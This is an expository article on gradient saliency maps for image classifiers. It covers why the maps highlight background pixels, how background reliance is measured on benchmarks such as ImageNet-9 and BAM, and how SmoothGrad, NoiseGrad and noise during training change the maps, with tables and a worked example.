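# Background pixels in gradient saliency maps: noise averaging and robust training as remedies

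## What a gradient saliency map shows and what visual coherence means

A gradient saliency map shows how sensitive an image classifier's output is to each pixel of its input. Researchers use these maps to find out which parts of a photograph led to a prediction. The maps tend to highlight pixels scattered across the background as well as the object itself, often in no pattern that a person can make out.

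There are two ways to clean up gradient saliency maps. SmoothGrad averages the maps of many noisy copies of the image, without changing the classifier. Adversarial training changes the classifier by training it on images altered to make it fail, which makes its maps cleaner without any averaging. Whether a cleaner map is also more accurate depends on why the original map highlighted background pixels.

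### From class score to map

Most of the classifiers in this literature are convolutional neural networks, which pass an image through successive layers of small learned filters and output one number per class. The number for class c on image x is called the class score, or logit, and is written S_c(x). The network predicts the class with the highest score, and a final softmax step turns the scores into probabilities that sum to one.

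The map for class c is the derivative of that score with respect to the image:

M_c(x) = ∂S_c(x)/∂x

A gradient saliency map has one entry per pixel (three in a colour image, for red, green and blue). Each entry is the rate at which the class score changes as that value changes, with all other values held fixed. Backpropagation, the procedure used to compute gradients during training, computes all the entries in a single backward pass.

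Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, proposed using the gradient to explain single predictions of any classifier. For a two-class problem, they took the gradient of the predicted probability. The sign of each entry shows whether raising that feature raises or lowers the probability, and its absolute value shows by how much. For a model that predicts whether a chemical compound causes mutations, they ranked the 142 molecular features by average gradient. Nine of ten substructures already known to be toxic ranked near the top, and five known to detoxify ranked near the bottom.

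Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) introduced the version for deep image classifiers in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. They start from a linear classifier, whose score is a weighted sum of the pixels plus a constant, S_c(I) = wᵀI + b. The size of each weight is the importance of its pixel. A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near a given image I₀ (the first-order Taylor expansion), and the weights of that function are the derivatives of S_c at I₀. The map therefore shows the weights of a linear approximation of the network that is valid only near that image.

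A large entry marks a pixel that needs to change the least to affect the score the most. Simonyan and colleagues added an important claim, that one can expect such pixels to correspond to the object's location. Some evidence came from the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge, where they turned their maps into bounding boxes. They got a top-5 error of 46.4% with a network trained without bounding boxes, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which was trained with them. But their boxes also depended on a colour-segmentation algorithm, which spread the highlights from the brightest pixels to the rest of the object because the map might capture only its most distinctive part. The result supports a rough link between gradient and object across many images, but it is weak evidence that any particular bright pixel lies on the object.

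### How the numbers become a picture

Each pixel has three derivatives, one for each colour channel, and they can be positive or negative and vary widely in size. The choice of how to turn them into colours affects how much background a viewer sees.

To combine the three colour channels, Simonyan and colleagues kept the largest gradient magnitude at each pixel. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) found in *SmoothGrad* that whether to keep the gradient's sign depends on the data. Handwritten digits in MNIST are always white, so a positive gradient is reliably evidence for the class. In photographs, a dark ball on a bright background gives negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background gives positive ones. Absolute values gave clearer maps on ImageNet, the large collection of labelled photographs that most of this work uses.

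A few pixels usually have much larger gradients than the rest. If the colour scale extends to the largest gradient, most other pixels appear close to black, and the map may look almost entirely black. Smilkov and colleagues therefore cap the values at the 99th percentile, so that the top one per cent share the brightest shade and the remaining pixels become visible in both the object and the background.

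Some methods also multiply each gradient by the value of its pixel, because in a linear system the product of weight and input is exactly what that input adds to the total. The product therefore looks like a contribution, while the gradient alone is only a rate. Multiplying also makes the maps sharper, but Smilkov and colleagues point out that the sharpness may come from the photograph, because an edge between black and white in the input can leave an edge in the product even where the gradient has none.

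Multiplying the gradient by the pixel values has a worse side effect, because any pixel encoded as 0 gets a value of 0 in the map, however sensitive the score is to it. Take a black ball on a white background, with black encoded as 0 and white as 1, and suppose that the gradient is 5 on the ball and 0.5 on the background. After multiplication, the ball has a value of 5 × 0 = 0 and the background has a value of 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. The map then highlights the background solely because of how it was rendered, even though the score is more sensitive to the ball.

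### Three maps that serve as comparisons

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a neutral baseline image x′, usually all black, and fades it step by step into the real one, x. For each pixel it averages the gradient along the way and multiplies by the total change in that pixel:

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

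where F is the network's output. The values add up to F(x) − F(x′), a property called completeness. (The original paper also claimed that the method is the only one of its kind to satisfy certain axioms; others later found counterexamples, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, proved uniqueness from different sets of axioms.) With a black baseline the factor in front is zero for every black pixel, so the black ball stays dark here as well.

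Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass through the ReLU, a unit in most of these networks that passes positive numbers on and replaces negative ones with zero. Ordinary backpropagation blocks the gradient wherever the ReLU's input was negative. Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (*Striving for Simplicity*, 2014) also block it wherever the gradient arriving from the layer above is negative. This gives sharp pictures, but, as the researchers note, the result is no longer a true gradient.

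*Grad-CAM* (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) computes gradients back to the last convolutional layer rather than to the pixels. It weights each of that layer's feature maps by the average gradient of the class score with respect to that map, adds the weighted maps together and sets negative values to zero. The result is a coarse heat map, 14 by 14 cells in the networks the paper describes, which is then enlarged to the size of the image.

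### Coherence and discriminativity

Smilkov and colleagues had no ground truth for scoring their maps, so they judged them by eye on two criteria. The first is visual coherence, which means that the highlights lie only on the object of interest and not on the background. The second is discriminativity, which means, for example, that in an image containing a monkey and a spoon, the map for "monkey" should concentrate on the monkey and the map for "spoon" on the spoon. To check discriminativity, they computed a map for each class, scaled both to run from 0 to 1, subtracted one from the other and coloured the difference from blue to red.

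A map can look coherent without distinguishing one class from another. Selvaraju and colleagues show a photograph of a cat and a dog for which Guided Backpropagation produces finely detailed maps, but the map for "tiger cat" is very similar to the map for "boxer". Anyone who saw only one of them might take it for a good explanation, since the highlights trace an animal. Selvaraju and colleagues say that a good visual explanation is both high-resolution and "class-discriminative", and these maps lack the second property.

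*Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?* (Kim, Seo et al., 2019) inspects coherence in two senses. The first is the one described above, and the second is whether maps for images of the same class highlight similar features. Maps can be coherent in the second sense but not the first. For example, if a classifier recognised ships by the water around them, its maps might consistently highlight the water instead of the ships.

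Some tests quantify coherence. In the pointing game, which Selvaraju and colleagues adapted, a map scores a hit if its brightest point falls inside an annotated instance of the object. Other researchers compute the share of a map's total saliency that falls inside a hand-drawn box. These tests are better than looking at a few examples because they cover many images and leave less room for selecting favourable ones, but they still measure agreement with where a person says the object is.

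### Faithfulness and background reliance

Visual coherence differs from faithfulness, the degree to which a map shows what the model uses for its decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. The paper is about language models, but little of its argument depends on language. Visual coherence is a matter of plausibility. A program that located the object in a photograph and highlighted it without consulting the classifier would produce perfectly coherent maps that were not at all faithful.

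Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that human judgement should not be used to test faithfulness, because people who understood the model well enough to judge an explanation wouldn't need it. They also reject human-provided labels, because an explanation should work for wrong predictions as well as right ones, and the labels introduce ideas about what the model *should* do. An annotator's outline of the object is such a label. They don't accept practical usefulness as a substitute test either. They imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon do better with it because a sensible-looking highlight would signal a correct answer, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached it.

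A heat map indicates which parts of the input matter, so one can test it by erasing the parts it ranks highest and checking whether the decision changes. Sundararajan and colleagues objected that the altered image may be unlike anything in the network's training data, and that the score may drop for that reason alone. No one has found a test that avoids all of these problems. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) advises researchers not to rely on plausibility alone, and not to claim faithfulness while its ground truth is an open question. A thesis on language models, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, which researchers approach through proxies that can disagree. Jacovi and Goldberg recommend asking how faithful a method is, and for which models and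 inputs, because they doubt that a strictly faithful method exists.

Background reliance is the degree to which a model's predictions depend on pixels outside the object, and it can be defined without a saliency map. The survey *White Box Methods for Explanations of Convolutional Neural Networks in Image Classification Tasks* (Ayyar, Benois-Pineau and Zemmari, 2021) retells the standard example of a network that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the picture. A faithful map for that network highlights the snow, while a map that highlighted only the animal would look right but hide the network's reliance on the background.

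### When the background lights up

With these terms apart, a common complaint about saliency maps turns out to have a gap in it. Written out, it runs like this:

1. The map gives large values to pixels in the background.
2. The object is what matters for the label.
3. So the map is wrong.

The conclusion does not follow, because the first premise is about the map and the second is about the world, or at least the people who labelled the photographs. Neither is about the classifier, which the map describes. To reach the conclusion, we must also assume that this classifier uses the object and not the background, and that a correct map gives large values only to pixels the classifier uses. Simonyan and colleagues make both assumptions when they expect high-gradient pixels to mark the object's location.

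The classifier may actually use the background. If so, the map is right and any problem lies in the model or its training data. Smilkov and colleagues raise this possibility first in their discussion, suggesting that pixels scattered seemingly at random might be central to how the network decides. Using the background isn't necessarily a fault, either. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where Integrated Gradients also highlights some of the leaf, and they remark that context may contribute to a prediction. They criticize box-based scores because these would rate the map lower for highlighting the leaf. If the leaf does contribute to the prediction, any method that removes it from the map makes the map less faithful.

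A gradient may also be correct about tiny changes and still be a poor measure of importance. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, so a gradient map shows nothing, although x is the only input. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 attributes the full output of 1 to x, because the first half of the path from 0 to 2 crosses the slope. Researchers call this problem saturation, and Baehrens and colleagues had already conceded that their gradients explain nothing where the predicted probability is flat.

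Saturation explains a dark object more directly than a bright background. It probably brightens the background through the colour scale, which shows relative values. If the network's confidence in the fireboat is so high that the gradients on the boat shrink, weak sensitivities elsewhere can fill the upper end of the scale. Sundararajan and colleagues use a picture of a fireboat to show gradients concentrating on irrelevant features.

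The remaining possibility is noise, meaning that pixels with little or no influence on the decision have large gradient values. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that the derivative of the class score fluctuates sharply at small scales. They tracked the derivatives for one pixel along a short path between two images that look identical to a person. The values changed significantly, even though the network's answer stayed correct all the way. If so, the derivative is exact for the image where it is computed but would be quite different for a nearly identical one. Under saturation, by contrast, the gradient can be steady and still be the wrong quantity to look at. Kim and colleagues complained two years later that nobody had rigorously verified either hypothesis, even though researchers had built a number of methods on them.

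The three explanations call for different remedies. Averaging over nearby images can help if the problem is local fluctuation. It does little for an object deep inside a flat region, where the gradients at nearby images are also near zero, and a classifier that relies on snow in the background needs different training. More than one explanation may hold for the same image, and the map looks the same in each case. Sundararajan and colleagues turned to axioms because of this difficulty, after every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish faults in the model, faults in the attribution method and side effects of altering the image. Reliance on the background is the easiest explanation to check without a map, by changing the background and seeing whether the prediction changes.

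## When the classifier really uses the background

Researchers measure background reliance by replacing everything behind the object and recording how much accuracy the classifier loses. This test doesn't use a saliency map, so its result can be used to check one. *DECAF* (Lei You, 2026) applies the test to single images. It starts with images that the classifier gets right when the background comes from the object's own class. It then counts the classifier as relying on the background if a background from a random class changes its answer or lowers the probability of the right class by at least 0.20.

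### ImageNet-9 and the background gap

The standard images for this test come from ImageNet-9, which Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built for *Noise or Signal*. They grouped 370 ImageNet classes into nine broad ones (dog, bird, vehicle, reptile, carnivore, insect, instrument, primate and fish), each with 5,045 training images and 450 test images. They cut out the objects with a segmentation algorithm called GrabCut and discarded the worst cut-outs in the test set by hand. For the new backgrounds, they took other photographs and covered the object in each with strips of the surrounding background.

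In the set called Mixed-Same, each object has a background from another image of its own class, so a bird may get another bird's sky. In Mixed-Rand, the background comes from a random class and gives no information about the right answer. The background gap is the difference in accuracy:

background gap = accuracy on Mixed-Same − accuracy on Mixed-Rand

Xiao and colleagues compare the two mixed sets with each other rather than with the original photographs because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and traces of the old background. Both sets have these flaws, which can lower accuracy whatever the new background is.

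The gap in accuracy between Mixed-Same and Mixed-Rand was 6 to 14 percentage points for networks trained on all of ImageNet, and 13 to 22 for networks trained only on images of the nine classes. ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, scored 82.3% on Mixed-Same and 76.3% on Mixed-Rand after training on ImageNet. It recognised most objects in both sets, but the background still affected its accuracy. Xiao and colleagues could not explain why training on all of ImageNet led to smaller gaps. Neither finer classes nor more images accounted for much of the difference.

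They also trained ResNet-50 on several versions of ImageNet-9 and tested each network on the others:

| Training images | Original photographs | Mixed-Same | Mixed-Rand | Background only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 86.0% | 73.8% | 53.6% | 40.5% |
| Mixed-Rand | 73.2% | 71.3% | 71.5% | 14.6% |
| Background only | 49.1% | 45.8% | 17.1% | 50.3% |

The network in the bottom row saw no objects during training, yet it classified 49.1% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained this way scored roughly 40 to 50% across several methods of removing the object. Backgrounds therefore contain a lot of information about the class, but this alone doesn't show that an ordinary classifier uses it. The top row gives better evidence, because a network trained on ordinary photographs scored 40.5% on backgrounds alone. A little of that accuracy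 may come from the covered area, since its size hints at the size of the missing object. A network trained on objects against black, which had never seen a background, scored about 23% on the same images.

Training on Mixed-Rand removed the gap, but accuracy on the original photographs fell from 86.0% to 73.2%. The background had been helping the ordinary network classify photographs correctly. Xiao and colleagues also show saliency maps of both networks for two images. The network trained on Mixed-Rand has maps that highlight more of the object, as one would expect if some of the background highlights in the ordinary network's maps were correct, although two images are only an illustration.

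By their count, the ordinary network needed the background for about 35% of the test photographs, meaning that it classified the original correctly but failed when the same object had a random background. This figure is probably too high, because it doesn't control for the effect of pasting an object onto a new background. In the table, accuracy falls 12 points from the original photographs even to Mixed-Same, where the new background still suits the class. The background caused the network to misclassify only about 3% of the photographs.

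Backgrounds can mislead a classifier far more often when someone chooses them to do so. Xiao and colleagues found that for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made a classifier name the background's class instead of the object's. They could try many backgrounds per object and needed only one to succeed, so this figure is not an error rate for ordinary use. Some backgrounds worked on many objects, however. The most effective insect background made a ResNet-50 label 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

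More accurate classifiers tended to lose less accuracy when the background changed. They still used the background, since they also did better on backgrounds alone, but they had improved faster at recognising objects in front of the wrong background. The trend had exceptions. Among five networks trained on ImageNet, the least accurate had a gap of 13.6 points and ResNet-50 had a gap of 6.0, but two networks slightly more accurate than ResNet-50 had gaps of 8.7 and 7.8.

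### Measurements on newer models

Vision models have changed a lot since 2020, but they still use the background. In *How Far Is Too Far?*, Bersch, Tran and Roig (2026) tested 35 models, including vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches, and CLIP, which learns from images with captions. They erased the object from ImageNet photographs and filled the hole with generated background. Six representative models, choosing among 1,000 classes, still named the missing object 13.3% of the time on average.

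Bersch and colleagues then pasted other objects into these empty scenes. Accuracy was about 9 to 19 points lower for the objects least similar to the missing one than for the most similar, and all 35 models showed this decline. They calculated similarity from the weights of trained classifiers, and a measure based on a dictionary's hierarchy of word meanings gave a different curve. Some backgrounds, more often rooms and streets than nature scenes, had the opposite effect. The models still got most of their information from the objects, since their accuracy on objects against plain backgrounds was only 12 to 16 points below their accuracy on the original photographs.

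*A Hard Background Pairing Transfers across Classifiers and Images* (Li, 2026) also found that more accurate classifiers rely less on the background. Li used half of a set of 40 ImageNet classifiers to find the most harmful way of assigning eight kinds of background to eight kinds of object. On new photographs, the other half averaged 50.3% accuracy with random assignments and 43.7% with the harmful one. To rule out pasting as the cause, Li included only the 14 classifiers whose accuracy barely changed when the objects were pasted back onto their own backgrounds. Among these, classifiers with higher ImageNet accuracy lost less accuracy under the harmful assignment (a rank correlation of −0.80). Most of the loss came from a few combinations, above all aeroplanes in front of buildings and trucks on the sea, so the average loss is a poor guide to the loss for any particular object.

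The benefit of more training data is less clear. In Li's sample, five classifiers trained on more than the standard ImageNet set lost 4.6 points, compared with 7.2 for the fifteen trained on that set alone, but five is a small group. *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (2025) instead reports larger background gaps for transformers pre-trained with DINOv2, a method that learns from unlabelled images, than for networks trained on ImageNet alone. It also reports a gap of only 2.4 points for a model designed to mask out parts of the image. The training objective matters as well. In *LeVLJEPA*, Kuhn, Serra and colleagues (2026) trained the same image network on the same 92 million captioned images with different objectives. Their own objective made the network more robust to background changes than those of CLIP and its successor SigLIP did.

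Reliance on the background also varies from image to image within one model. In *Corner Cases*, Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025) pasted objects at several sizes into either their own background, with the original object erased, or a random one. When the object filled a quarter of the image, ConvNeXt-Base, a modern convolutional network, scored 79.8% with the object's own background and 67.4% with a random one. When the object filled a sixteenth, the scores were 59.6% and 20.2%, so the gap grew from about 12 points to 39. A bright background in a saliency map is therefore more likely to reflect real use of the background when the object is small, which is also when the map looks most scattered.

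### Two classifiers trained on the same images

In *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, Yang and Kim (2019) built a benchmark, BAM, for which they knew beforehand which part of the image mattered. They pasted ten kinds of object, such as dogs and backpacks, into ten kinds of scene, such as bamboo forests and bedrooms. Each pairing appears in 1,000 of the 100,000 images, so the scene does not help predict the object. They then trained two ResNet-50 networks on these images, one to name the object and one to name the scene.

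To confirm that the networks used different parts of the image, they removed each part in turn. Guessing would give 10%.

| Network | Full image | Scene replaced with grey | Object removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object classifier | 91.1% | 93.1% | 9.7% |
| Scene classifier | 94.0% | 9.8% | 95.5% |

Suppose both networks correctly classify a picture of a dog in a bamboo forest, and a saliency method produces the same map for both, with every highlight on the dog. The map is visually coherent and is right for the object classifier, but it is wrong for the scene classifier, which does at least as well with no dog in the picture. An accurate map for the scene classifier would highlight the bamboo, and a viewer who expected to see the dog would probably call it noisy.

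Even if a network names scenes, we can't conclude that its saliency map should highlight the forest, because the label doesn't determine which parts of the image the network uses. Yang and Kim showed this in another experiment, in which they trained a series of scene classifiers and varied how many of the ten scenes had dogs in them. When only the bamboo forests had dogs, removing the dog lowered accuracy on bamboo forests from 97% to 78%. When all ten scenes had dogs, it lowered accuracy only from 95% to 93%. Both networks classify the same picture as a bamboo forest, but the dog is important evidence for the first and nearly irrelevant to the second, so a map that highlights the dog could be right for one network and wrong for the other.

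Yang and Kim used these networks to score saliency methods. They measured how much more saliency the object received in the object classifier's maps than in the scene classifier's. Among the saliency maps, this difference was largest for Grad-CAM, and it was larger for SmoothGrad than for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM was also the only one to closely follow the dog's changing importance across the series of scene classifiers. Guided Backpropagation traced the dog's edges in every network, whether or not the dog mattered to the classification.

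The ranking changed when the researchers tested the scene classifier alone, checking whether the pasted object received less saliency than the piece of scene it covered. The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed this test most often, ahead of SmoothGrad. Averaging had made the two networks easier to tell apart by their maps, but it was worse at keeping saliency off an object that mattered little. The benchmark requires only that the object receive less saliency and doesn't specify how much it should receive. The scene classifier was slightly more accurate with the object removed, so the object had some effect, and a faint highlight on it need not be an error.

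Coherence is therefore a valid test of a map only when separate evidence shows that the classifier relies on the object. BAM's object classifier meets this condition because it loses no accuracy when grey replaces the scene, so strong highlights on the scene are good evidence of a fault in its map. An ordinary ImageNet classifier meets it for some images but not others. Before treating highlights on the background as noise, one would have to place that object on several other backgrounds and check that the prediction holds. If the prediction changes, some of the highlights may be correct, but replacing the whole background at once cannot show which ones.

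## SmoothGrad: averaging gradients over noisy copies of the image

If a classifier keeps its answer when the background changes, bright specks behind the object in its saliency map are likely to be gradient noise. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that such noise comes from sharp local fluctuations in the gradient. If so, the gradient at a single image partly reflects fluctuations specific to that image, and SmoothGrad's average over many noisy copies should better show which pixels affect the classifier's answer.

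### Why the gradient might fluctuate

The SmoothGrad paper's direct evidence is a plot of one pixel's derivatives along a straight line between two images that look identical. The images are x and x + ε, where ε is one random change with a standard deviation of 0.01 per pixel value. At each step, the plot shows the derivatives for the pixel's red, green and blue values divided by the largest entry in the whole gradient, to check that the changes are large enough to matter.

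One pixel in one image is only an illustration. Each curve is also a ratio to the largest entry in the gradient, so it can move because that entry changed elsewhere in the image.

The structure of these networks gives a more general reason to expect jumps. Each ReLU is on or off, depending on the sign of its input. As long as no unit switches, the network computes one linear function of the pixels and its gradient stays constant. When a unit switches, the image has crossed into a region with a different linear function, and the gradient can jump. In *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks*, Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2019) calculate the distance to the border that a unit creates as |z| / ‖∇z‖, where z is the unit's input and ∇z is the gradient of z with respect to the image. The region ends at the nearest of these borders. A single unit with an input close to zero is enough to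 put a border right next to the image, and a large classifier has many units.

Borders make a map noisy only if the gradients on either side differ substantially. To study how similar nearby gradients are, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017), in *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, built networks that take a single number as input, with 200 units per layer, and computed the derivative at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the derivative drifts like a random walk, so neighbouring inputs have similar derivatives. With 24 layers, it looks like white noise, in which neighbouring values are unrelated.

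They also derived how fast the similarity disappears with depth. The gradient is a sum over all paths through the network, and a path contributes only if every ReLU along it is on. Suppose each of two inputs switches on half the units in every layer, and a quarter of the units are on for both. Then half of the units that are on for one input are also on for the other, so the share of common paths halves with each layer. After L layers the correlation between the two gradients is 1/2^L, or about 0.001 for ten layers. The correlation falls much more slowly in ResNets, where skip connections add a layer's input to its output. In ResNets with batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside the network, it falls roughly as 1/√L.

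This analysis describes networks with random weights, before training. Balduzzi and colleagues expect shattering to decrease during training and call its effect during training an open problem. Their assumption about shared units also suits two unrelated images better than two nearly identical ones, which will share most of their active units. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) cites work that found relatively simple linear regions near the data in trained networks. Shattering therefore makes the fluctuation hypothesis plausible but does not establish it for a trained classifier. Many researchers have accepted it anyway, and *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) calls it "convincing".

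### The algorithm and its settings

An exact average over all images near x would be an integral over hundreds of thousands of dimensions, which nobody can compute directly. SmoothGrad estimates it by sampling:

1. Choose a class c, a noise level σ and a number of copies n.
2. Make n copies of the image. To every pixel value in every copy, add a separate random number from a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ.
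3. Compute the gradient of the class score S_c at each copy.
4. Average the n gradients, pixel by pixel.
5. Turn the average into a picture in the same way as a plain gradient.

As a formula, with M_c for the plain gradient map:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) Σᵢ M_c(x + εᵢ), where each εᵢ is drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The class stays fixed throughout, even if the classifier would give some of the noisy copies a different label.

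Smilkov and colleagues express the noise level as a percentage of the range between the smallest and largest pixel values. They compared several levels on five photographs of gazelles and judged that 10 to 20% best balanced the sharpness of the map with preserving the structure of the image. They add that the ideal level depends on the image.

The best noise level also depends heavily on the data and the model. *Model Reconstruction from Model Explanations* (2018) reports that no noise level seemed to produce a sharp map for two classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. On MNIST, the best standard deviation for the noise was 1,000 times that of the images. Copies with that much noise contain practically nothing of the original digit, so even a clean-looking map can hardly describe how the classifier treats that digit.

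Smilkov and colleagues saw little change in the maps beyond 50 copies. Each copy needs its own forward and backward pass, so a map from 50 copies takes about 50 times as much computation as a plain gradient. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used only 20 copies, with σ = 0.1. In *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, Bacha and George (2025) used the original settings of 10% noise and 50 copies to clean up maps of the training-image regions that influenced a prediction.

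Computing one map and blurring it takes less computation than SmoothGrad. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) compared the two approaches for Integrated Gradients and for the gradient multiplied by the input. Blurring put more of the highlights in the right place in every case but one, a ResNet-18 with the gradient multiplied by the input. But blurring loses fine detail because it averages neighbouring pixels of one image, whereas SmoothGrad averages the same pixel over many images.

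### A two-pixel example

Take an image with only two pixels, each with a value from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The object pixel is x₁, the background pixel is x₂, and the class score is

S(x₁, x₂) = x₁ + 0.1 sin(50x₂)

Turning the object pixel from black to white raises the score by 1. The background pixel adds a small, fast ripple that changes the score by at most 0.2. The gradient is (1, 5 cos(50x₂)), or (1, 5) at the black image (0, 0). A saliency map would therefore show the background pixel five times as bright as the object pixel, although it has at most a fifth of the influence. The derivative of 5 is accurate only for tiny changes, because the ripple turns downward once x₂ reaches about 0.03.

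Adding normally distributed noise and averaging leaves the first entry at 1, since the slope for the object pixel is the same everywhere. The second entry shrinks to 5e^(−(50σ)²/2):

| Noise level σ | Object pixel | Background pixel |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain gradient) | 1 | 5 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.00002 |

At σ = 0.1 the copies spread over several waves of the ripple, so the upward and downward slopes cancel. At σ = 0.02 most copies stay on the same upward slope, so the background pixel remains three times as bright as the object. *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proves more generally that taking a gradient amplifies rapid variation in a function and that averaging over noisy inputs damps it. Here the derivative multiplies the ripple's height of 0.1 by 50, and averaging reduces the resulting gradient.

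These values are for an exact average, which would need infinitely many copies. With σ = 0.1, the background derivative varies from copy to copy with a standard deviation of about 3.5. Averaging 50 copies leaves a standard error of 3.5/√50, or about 0.5, which is half the brightness of the object pixel. Reducing it to 0.05 would take 5,000 copies. *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) cites a proof that SmoothGrad's error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of copies. A map can therefore stop changing visibly long before it is accurate, since going from 50 copies to 100 removes only about 29% of the sampling error.

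Hill, McKee and colleagues (2025) try to avoid this extra computation in *Smoothed Differentiation Efficiently Mitigates Shattered Gradients in Explanations*. They break the average down into expected derivatives for the parts of the network and smooth only the non-linear units that cause the shattering, rather than averaging whole gradients over many samples.

Averaging cancels the background derivative because the derivative is positive on some copies and negative on others. Taking absolute values first would prevent this, and the background pixel's average would settle at about 3.2 no matter how many copies were used. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that only the signed average is the exact gradient of a smoothed version of the model.

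The example favours SmoothGrad because its background pixel contributes only ripple to the score. If the score also contained a steady term of 0.3x₂, the exact average at σ = 0.1 would be about (1, 0.3), and the background pixel would keep some of its brightness. That would be correct, since the classifier would be using the background. In this example, averaging removes the part of the gradient that changes sign from copy to copy and leaves the steady part.

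### The original experiments

Smilkov and colleagues tested SmoothGrad on Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, and on a small network for MNIST. They inspected a random sample of 200 images by eye and found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradient or Integrated Gradients maps. Guided Backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but often failed on images with a uniform background. In pictures with two objects, such as a cat and a dog, SmoothGrad also seemed to separate the classes best. Averaging Integrated Gradients or Guided Backpropagation maps over noisy copies of the image made them more coherent too.

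They had no quantitative score, and they don't report how many of the 200 images improved or whether anyone judged the maps without knowing which method produced them. A random sample is better evidence than a few chosen pictures, but the comparison shows only that the maps looked better to the people who invented the method.

SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background. This is consistent with the fluctuation hypothesis, because a plain background has little information for the classifier to use, so specks there are more likely to be noise. They are also easier to see. But Smilkov and colleagues suggest another possible cause: random noise may affect some textures more than others. Noise barely alters a patch of grass, but it makes a clear sky grainy, and the network may process a grainy sky quite differently. The derivatives in the sky might then be small on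 every noisy copy, so their average would be small without any cancellation.

Looking at the individual copies could distinguish these explanations. If the derivatives for the sky are large on each copy but vary in sign, the average is small because they cancel. If they are small on each copy, the noise has changed how the network responds to the sky, and the averaged map describes the noisy copies rather than the original image. Smilkov and colleagues don't report this comparison. They call their case a plausibility argument and ask for further evidence for or against it.

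### Noise during training

Adding random noise to the training images is an old way to reduce overfitting. Smilkov and colleagues found that it also makes saliency maps cleaner. They tested the MNIST network and Inception with training noise, with averaging over noisy copies, with both, and with neither. Each method made the maps cleaner on its own, and using both gave the most coherent maps, again judged by eye.

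A likely reason is that a network trained on noisy copies of an image has to give the same answer for all of them, which favours a score that varies smoothly around that image. Smilkov and colleagues suggest that training could also encourage smoothness directly, by penalising large derivatives or large differences between the derivatives of neighbouring pixels.

Unlike averaging, training with noise produces a different classifier. The new classifier may have a cleaner map because it has learned to ignore fine detail that the noise destroys and uses different features instead. A clean map from the retrained network is therefore not evidence that the specks in the original network's map were wrong. The same is true of adversarial training.

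### NoiseGrad: noise on the weights

Bykov, Hedström and colleagues, in *NoiseGrad* (2021), doubt that SmoothGrad works only by averaging out small fluctuations. In their experiments, noise of 10 to 20% pushed images across the decision boundary, where the predicted class changes, and accuracy fell significantly. They suspect that SmoothGrad also collects gradients from near that boundary, where the classifier's output changes most steeply.

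The step in the single-pixel plot is at least ten times smaller than the noise that SmoothGrad adds, which gives some support to this doubt. In the two-pixel example, a ripple fast enough to show up within such a step would vanish at a noise level of a few per cent, so fluctuations too small to see can't explain why the method needs 10 to 20% noise. Either the derivative also fluctuates over larger distances, or the larger noise has some other effect. If Bykov and colleagues are right, SmoothGrad might also help with saturation, because strong noise can move some copies out of a flat region to where the gradient is informative.

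NoiseGrad applies noise to the network's weights instead of the image. It multiplies every weight by a random number with mean 1, computes the gradient, and averages the maps from many altered networks. Users set the noise so that the networks lose about 5% of their accuracy above chance. FusionGrad combines SmoothGrad and NoiseGrad, typically with ten altered networks and ten noisy images.

To score the methods, Bykov and colleagues placed MNIST digits on randomly chosen CIFAR-10 photographs, so that the background carried no information about the digit. They trained a nine-layer ResNet on these images and tested it on 256 of them:

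| Method | Localisation | Faithfulness | Instability (lower is better) | Sparseness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.732 | 0.341 | 0.076 | 0.627 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.826 | 0.347 | 0.059 | 0.531 |
| NoiseGrad | 0.835 | 0.364 | 0.022 | 0.579 |
| FusionGrad | 0.844 | 0.370 | 0.015 | 0.572 |

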